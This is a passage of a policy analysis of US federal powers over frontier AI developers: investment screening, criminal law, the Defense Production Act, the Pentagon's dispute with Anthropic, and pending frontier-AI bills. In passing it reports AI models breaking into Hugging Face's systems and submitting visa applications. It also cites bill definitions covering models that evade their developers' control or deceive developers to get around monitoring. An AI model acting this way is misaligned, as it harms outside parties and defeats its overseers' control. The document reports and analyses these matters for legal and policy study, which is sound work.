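The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of agencies, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to important technical information. The Committee can attach conditions to a deal, and the President can block it or force the investor to sell. In 2023 the Committee reportedly made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its stake in Rain AI, an American chip start-up.

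Frontier developers need enormous amounts of money and have raised some of it abroad, including from Abu Dhabi's fund MGX, which has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. If such a deal gave the investor access to model weights, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could require strict security measures. But it can address only risks that arise from the foreign investment, not those a model would pose even if all the developer's shareholders were American. Small passive stakes usually fall outside its review.

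Since January 2025 a separate Treasury programme has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. It bans investment in developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of models for certain military or surveillance purposes. Above 10^23 operations, the investor has to notify the Treasury. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

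6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the level for a ban, so an investor in a company with a model like V3 would only have had to notify the Treasury, unless the model had a forbidden purpose. The Treasury reportedly questioned the American investment firm Benchmark in 2025 about its stake in Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots. Manus had built its product on other companies' models, so it was unclear whether the programme applied. In December 2025 Congress put outbound screening into law and told the Treasury to write new rules. The programme limits the money and expertise that Chinese developers get from Americans but does not regulate models developed in the United States.

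### Criminal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, and a separate statute punishes fraud by electronic communication with up to 20 years in prison. Both laws apply whatever tool the offender uses, including AI. In 2024 prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and automated accounts to play them. They alleged that the scheme earned him more than $10 million in royalties.

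Developers are much harder to prosecute, because these crimes require intent. A company that sells a general-purpose model knows that some customers will misuse it, but knowing this doesn't make the company an accomplice to a particular crime. Prosecutors would have a better case if employees kept helping a customer they knew was breaking into hospitals.

The incidents of 2026 would be harder to prosecute, because the models themselves broke into computers. The law treats a company as acting through its employees, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Curi reports that the administration was responding to "fraudulent" use of government systems by Anthropic after one of its models submitted visa applications, but criminal fraud also requires a person who meant to deceive. Lack of intent would be a weaker defence if a company kept running the same kind of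 test after learning that its models attack outsiders. A prosecutor could then argue that employees deliberately ignored what would happen. That argument is untested, and a jury might decide that the employees were only careless.

The Institute for Law & AI also lists the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act among the less promising options. The Act lets the government seek an injunction before anyone makes a weapon, which most criminal laws don't allow. But it mainly forbids knowingly working on a biological weapon, so it applies more readily to a terrorist cell than to a company that publishes a general-purpose model.

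### Stopping a release at home

Suppose an American developer with only American investors is about to release a model. The developer's tests show that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and it has published those results. It has not misled its customers or shareholders, so the FTC has no deception case and the SEC has nothing to correct. There is no foreign investment to review and no obvious foreign threat to justify an IEEPA order. Nobody at the company intends harm, and no crime has occurred yet.

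The FTC has the best remaining option. It can ask a federal judge for an injunction when it believes a company is about to break the law. It could argue that releasing the model would be an unfair practice, because mass illness is a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid. The developer would reply that a future criminal would cause the injury, that most users would benefit, and that Congress never meant consumer law to cover biological weapons. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that last point without deferring to the FTC. The agency might win if the evidence were frightening enough, but it would have to reject much of its own reasoning in the Rytr case.

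The Institute for Law & AI places another emergency power, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, in its lower group. It lets a President who has proclaimed war or a national emergency close radio stations and take control of certain equipment that emits radio waves. Congress wrote it for broadcasting, and a President would have to interpret it very broadly to shut down a data centre. Officials who had to act by Friday would more likely send another export letter, which could stop foreigners from using the model but not Americans.

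## The Defense Production Act and the government's power as a customer

The government also has some power over AI companies because it needs supplies. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can make a company put defence orders ahead of its other work and answer questions about its business. As a buyer, the government can write conditions into its contracts and buy from someone else if a company refuses them. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use both powers against Anthropic, and two courts have since disagreed about the limits of his authority.

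### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let several of the Act's original powers expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. A President can therefore use the Act to place an order with an AI company but not to seize its model weights.

Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts for goods and services and to prioritise those contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an official attaches a rating to the order, and the company must normally accept the order and fill it before any unrated order that would delay it. If the Air Force placed a rated order for computing time and the cloud company's data centres were full, a commercial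 customer would have to wait. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the Act, including by studying whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS has long used the section for compulsory surveys of manufacturers.

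It's uncertain whether either power is in force today. Title I and section 705, like all but four sections of the Act, expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The administration has kept citing the Act since then. In October it announced Defense Production Act funding for fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). In November the Pentagon announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations, in a notice that Newsroom America categorised under the Act. These steps suggest officials believe they still have some authority, but the funding comes under a different title of the Act, and a survey can be voluntary.

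If the powers have lapsed, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably place new rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. The law firm Haynes Boone explains these effects in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, written after the 2025 lapse.

### Biden's reporting scheme

President Biden based the reporting duties in his 2023 AI order on section 705. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order tied these duties to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which frames safety as a question of supply. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring these reports.

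In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to replace one-off surveys with a regular schedule. Every quarter, a company would have told BIS whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions would have covered:

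- the company's training activities and how it protected them from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, but never finished it. In January 2025, Trump repealed the Biden order that had led to the rule. Section 705 didn't change, so if it is in force, a President could restart the reports with a new order.

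### Can a supply law require safety reports?

Supporters of the scheme could rely on the Act's breadth. Its definition of "national defense" covers protecting critical infrastructure as well as making weapons, and section 705 leaves much to the President's discretion. The military now buys frontier models, so it has an ordinary procurement reason to ask whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them, and red-team reports help answer those questions.

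Critics reply that Congress wanted to know whether factories could produce enough, and that requiring regular safety reports amounts to regulation. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have interpreted "national defense" so broadly that a wartime law has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported that an invocation in June 2026 concerned munitions, which is closer to the law's original purpose.

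No court ruled on Biden's scheme. The government could probably have justified asking about computing capacity, security and reliability, since these affect what the military can buy. It would have had more trouble justifying questions about whether a consumer chatbot manipulates lonely users. After *Loper Bright*, a judge rather than the agency would decide which questions the law allows. Section 705 also only lets the government collect information, so an official who received a frightening report would need another law to act on it.

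### Can it compel access to a model?

In 2026, Hegseth proposed going further by using the Act to obtain Anthropic's model Claude without the company's limits on military use.

Title I would easily cover an order for a model that a company already sells on its usual terms. An order that changes those terms is harder to justify. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms. The government could have answered that the limits were only in the contract, so supplying Claude without them required no new product. Commerce can also direct a company to accept an order that it could otherwise reject. An order to retrain Claude to stop it from refusing certain requests would be much more doubtful, because Anthropic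 would have to build something it had never sold.

Models that a company uses only internally raise another difficulty. A supplier can reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. This exception fits an internally deployed model fairly well. Commerce could override this exception too, but the rule suggests that its drafters were thinking of goods already on the market.

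The Act is even less suited to keeping a model away from other customers. Title I lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. But before using it to control the general civilian market in a material, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without serious disruption to that market. A model isn't scarce, because its developer can copy it at will. The chips that run it are scarce, so a President could more plausibly reserve some of them for the military.

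Section 708, one of the Act's permanent sections, lets competitors make agreements for national defence with the government's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out those agreements. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. AI companies could use this protection to share security measures if officials accepted that the agreement served national defence.

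### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most details of the dispute come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides largely did not contest. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

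In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

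Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth warned, he would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential and compel it to serve without restrictions. As Judge Lin later remarked, the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable to it.

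Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering emails from other customers.

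Under Secretary Emil Michael then wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

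| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

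In California, Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer, government lawyers had dropped that theory, because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it. They argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

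Judge Lin found no evidence for this either. The Pentagon tests each version before using it and had recorded no such concern before the dispute became public. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, because the statute covers only purchases for certain national security systems.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. A company could therefore be a supply-chain risk if it limits what the Pentagon can do with its product, even if it sets those limits openly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court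 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court found "ample support" for the label.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce its licence terms becomes a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell software under licences of this kind.

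Henderson probably has the better reading. Words in a list usually take some of their meaning from their neighbours, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest hostile conduct. "Extract data" is more neutral, which supports the majority's reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the law's legislative history points to threats other than a disagreement over contract terms. But the majority also relied on courts' deference to the military on security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same three judges had in April weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing in wartime.

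On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

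For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of purchases that the 2018 Act covers. Unless a higher court overturns it, Judge Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and Hegseth from imposing the boycott on contractors. Neither ruling requires the military to buy Claude.

### Conditions in ordinary contracts

Most conditions on government purchases cause far less trouble. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to avoid depending on a single AI supplier and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. That July, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the budget office told agencies to put these requirements into contracts and collect basic documentation about each model, and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.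 These rules protect the government as a customer and mostly don't address whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. They must also use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's approval.

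Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. The instruction covers subcontractors too. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year if it needs the company, but must report them to the White House.

Officials can drop a supplier more easily by cancelling its contract than by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Federal contracts usually let the government withdraw for its own convenience, so it wouldn't have to prove that the company might sabotage anything. A company could still sue if officials cancelled its contract to punish its speech, but it would have to prove their motive.

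The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, according to its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Their effect will depend largely on the wording. A ban on remote shutdown wouldn't affect Anthropic, which can't shut down an installed model anyway, but a clause that treated every limit on use as a way to "prevent use" would revive the dispute. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to civil liberties.

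### When a purchase condition changes everyone's product

Government purchasing can change what other buyers get, as it did with cars in the 1960s. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. The agency asked for features such as padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. It bought only tens of thousands of the about nine million cars sold each year, but manufacturers didn't want to run separate production lines for so few, so they made many of the features standard. In 1966 Congress authorised safety rules for all cars, and the first of those rules drew heavily on the purchasing standards.

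AI companies can separate their customers more easily, because filters and terms of use are simple to vary. Anthropic made Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and gave them looser terms and fewer safeguards than the commercial version. It didn't have to change what it offered the public.

Training a second frontier model from scratch is much more expensive, so conditions on the underlying model would affect more than the government's own purchases. If the Pentagon bought only models whose developers protected the weights against a foreign intelligence service, a developer would have to secure its commercial servers as well as the government's copy, because a thief could take nearly the same weights from either. Every customer would benefit from the better security.

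### Why buying power is a poor substitute for regulation

Purchase conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and an American start-up that sells only to consumers have no federal contracts to lose. Even for Anthropic, $200 million over two years was a modest sum. The company told the court that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but that estimate included business with defence contractors as well as agencies. Hegseth's most powerful threat was the boycott, but Judge Lin held that he had no authority to impose it.

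A government that is both buyer and regulator can also want opposite things from the same company. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much. In June the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to newer models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. The two actions are consistent if the government wants the strongest tools for itself and wants to deny them to its enemies. But that goal reflects its interests as a customer, and pursuing it does little to address the risk that an autonomous weapon will misfire or that a model will escape its operators' control.

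The same tension exists in the review of new models, because officials have a reason to hold an unusually dangerous model back from the public while their colleagues in the military have a reason to want it sooner. Trump signed NSPM-11 three days after the order that created the voluntary review. News reports cited by Judge Lin indicated that, while the Pentagon was defending its label in court, the NSA had begun using Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had caused much of the government's alarm.

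## Bills that would create binding federal powers

In June 2026 federal officials restricted Anthropic's models on doubtful legal grounds, and their reviews of new models depend on developers' consent. Congress could replace both arrangements with a statute. Since September 2025 members have put forward five main proposals, none of which has passed either chamber. All five would impose binding duties on frontier developers, and the newest would also let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

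### The five proposals

The oldest of these bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The security company ObjectSecurity says a developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

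The AI Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers that aren't cooperating with the testing programme from releasing a model, but a company could hand over its model, do badly in the tests and still release it. This is weaker than the description in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which says the bill would keep a model off the market until it meets safety criteria. The sponsors mainly want evidence for later laws. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the testers would report on behaviour such as self-replication and scheming, and recommend standards and licensing rules. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the Department of Energy would have 360 days to produce this plan and could consider nationalisation.

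On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft had four more sponsors, two from each party, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. It would also have kept the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information in force until 2035, American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. Companies in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws rely on that law. Critics mostly objected to a clause that would have barred states for three years from regulating model development.

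Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer.

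Two more proposals followed in December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. They have not formally introduced the bill, which is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor.

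The table compares S. 2938 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the two December proposals. The last two columns are based on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and a dash marks a point that their comparison doesn't cover.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
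| Who decides | Energy Department | Commerce Department | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, and the Commerce Secretary |
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | The company, checked by private auditors and verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Internal deployment | Ban covers market release only | Covered | – | Covered |
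| Approval first | Testing required, but no pass mark | No | Yes | Tests and government standards come first |
| Power to block | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | Emergency orders | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, plus emergency orders |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | – | Civil penalties |
| Liability for harm | None added | None added for developers; verifiers mostly immune | – | Developers liable for models' unintended acts against others |
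| Start | Programme within 90 days | Emergency orders at once, most duties after a year | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| State law | Not displaced | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

Trahan's revision keeps the private verifiers and the power to block, but leaves stronger state laws in force. The SAFE draft is also the only one that would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve.

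### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, is about preventing catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
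- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate attacks, none of the attacks would reach the threshold. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

Duties would grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include stolen weights and, in some cases, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

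A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it did. Every three months, it would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by Commerce. Unlike an auditor under the White House Accord, the verifier would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how much drug discovery would have to speed up to justify a small chance of a pandemic.

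Because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, unless it belonged to a larger group. That is a poor fit for a bill meant to cover internal deployment, since a company with no products may use its best models entirely for its own research. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with half of 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

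The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In urgent cases the Secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The company would get a hearing and see the evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

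Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But courts could not review a provisional order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose a model for six weeks on the Secretary's preliminary judgement. The June export order lasted 18 days.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's. He cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply.

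### One model under two bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on 1 March 2030. In its own tests, the model sometimes gives a novice useful help with making a dangerous virus, but the company believes a new filter will block such answers. It wants its engineers to start using the model the next day and plans a public release on 1 May.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the engineers start on 2 March because the company needs no approval. The company's verifier last reported in January and owes no regular report until July. If the verifier sees the virus results and considers the danger imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Suppose instead that the verifier trusts the filter. The company releases the model on 1 May with a public report on its tests, and a week later outside researchers get past the filter.

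The Secretary issues a provisional order on 10 May, when the public has had the model for nine days. If the company waits the full ten days to request a hearing, the Secretary has until 19 June to rule on it and until 24 June to issue a final order. With hosted access, the company can switch the model off and check its logs for misuse, but the order would be almost useless if the company had published the weights.

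Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators test the model before the engineers get it. The evaluators have a good chance of finding the filter's weakness in March, while only they and the developer's staff have access. The company must then bring the model up to the government's standards, and the Secretary can block the release if it remains too dangerous.

If the filter works, however, the FRONTIER Act gives the better result, because the public safely gets a useful model on 1 May. Under the SAFE draft, cautious evaluators might spend another two months trying to break a sound filter, and a foreign competitor could release its model first.

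### Licences, blocking orders and audits

Schiff's bill would create a licensing system for advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on audits and published reports, and reserve blocking orders for emergencies. The choice between these approaches matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is safe, because the law then has to determine whether it can be released.

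Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to wait for FDA approval, however long it takes.

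Americans had owed their protection largely to one stubborn official, which is a good argument for licensing. When a regulator is slow or short of staff, a product that needs a licence stays off the market, while one that the regulator can only block goes on sale. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about the model than the government does. A licensing requirement would apply early enough to control open weights, although it would raise the problem of prior restraint.

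Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for drugs. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and a frontier model could be out of date by then. A clinical trial can measure whether a drug works because the drug treats a particular disease and stays the same after approval. There is no obvious equivalent for AI models, since developers keep changing them and customers use them for almost anything. Large companies can also afford a licence more easily than newcomers can, which may help explain why OpenAI once openly advocated licensing, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls.

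Another objection, suggested by the events of 2026, is that officials could withhold a licence to punish a company. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic over its contract terms could have done far more damage that way. Congress could set public criteria, deadlines and quick appeals, but a vindictive official could use Kelsey's tactic of asking for more information as effectively as a careful one.

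If the government could block individual models, most would come out on time and officials could concentrate on the few that worried them. This would work only if officials learned of the danger early enough and could meet the legal test for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of disaster from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

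In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon but can rarely show that anyone is about to try. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but defines it more loosely, as a "present or impending" risk.

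The Federal Aviation Administration can both license aircraft and block them from flying, but neither power prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and its officials did not fully understand a new system that could push the aircraft's nose down. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than many other countries. Aviation regulators at least had decades of accident investigations and agreed engineering standards to draw on, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure.

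Audits with published results require the least from the government. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" can. He wants these verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill would make them only partly accountable. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed proved unsafe, but victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

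Competition could also favour the most lenient verifier, since each developer chooses its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims already depend on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they have picked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another audit plan, suggests that the government could assess roughly five leading labs itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

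The SAFE draft takes this approach, which resembles how the government supervises nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, so it doesn't depend on what the operator chooses to report. But a reactor stays in one place, whereas a developer can run copies of a model in many data centres and a thief can steal a copy. The government would also have to hire far more AI specialists than CAISI can afford.

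The SAFE draft's liability rule would help after harm has occurred. If it had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face could probably have claimed damages for the break-in by OpenAI's models without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that it is also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. The threat of damages should make companies more careful about break-ins, but it is a weaker deterrent against a pandemic because no company could pay the damages.

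### State laws and preemption

California and New York already have laws regulating frontier developers. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

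Neither state requires approval before release. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) attributed the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which put more weight on liability. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order to try to get rid of state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify these laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

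State frontier AI laws would be harder to challenge. The department would have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and there is no federal frontier AI statute for California's law to conflict with. It could argue that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states. A compelled-speech challenge might be more likely to succeed, since developers have to publish their safety plans, although courts often allow governments to require factual disclosures from businesses.

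Congress can override state laws directly, which is called preemption. The June draft would have preempted state rules on how developers train, evaluate and release models. DLA Piper's *US Federal* counted three state frontier laws that the draft might override, but said that laws on companion chatbots and laws of general application would survive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

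The July bill covered fewer subjects but had no end date. It would have displaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the core of the California and New York laws. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favoured the bill, described it as overriding new state laws. The text is less clear, because it would have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. A court might have had to decide whether California's existing duties counted as new.

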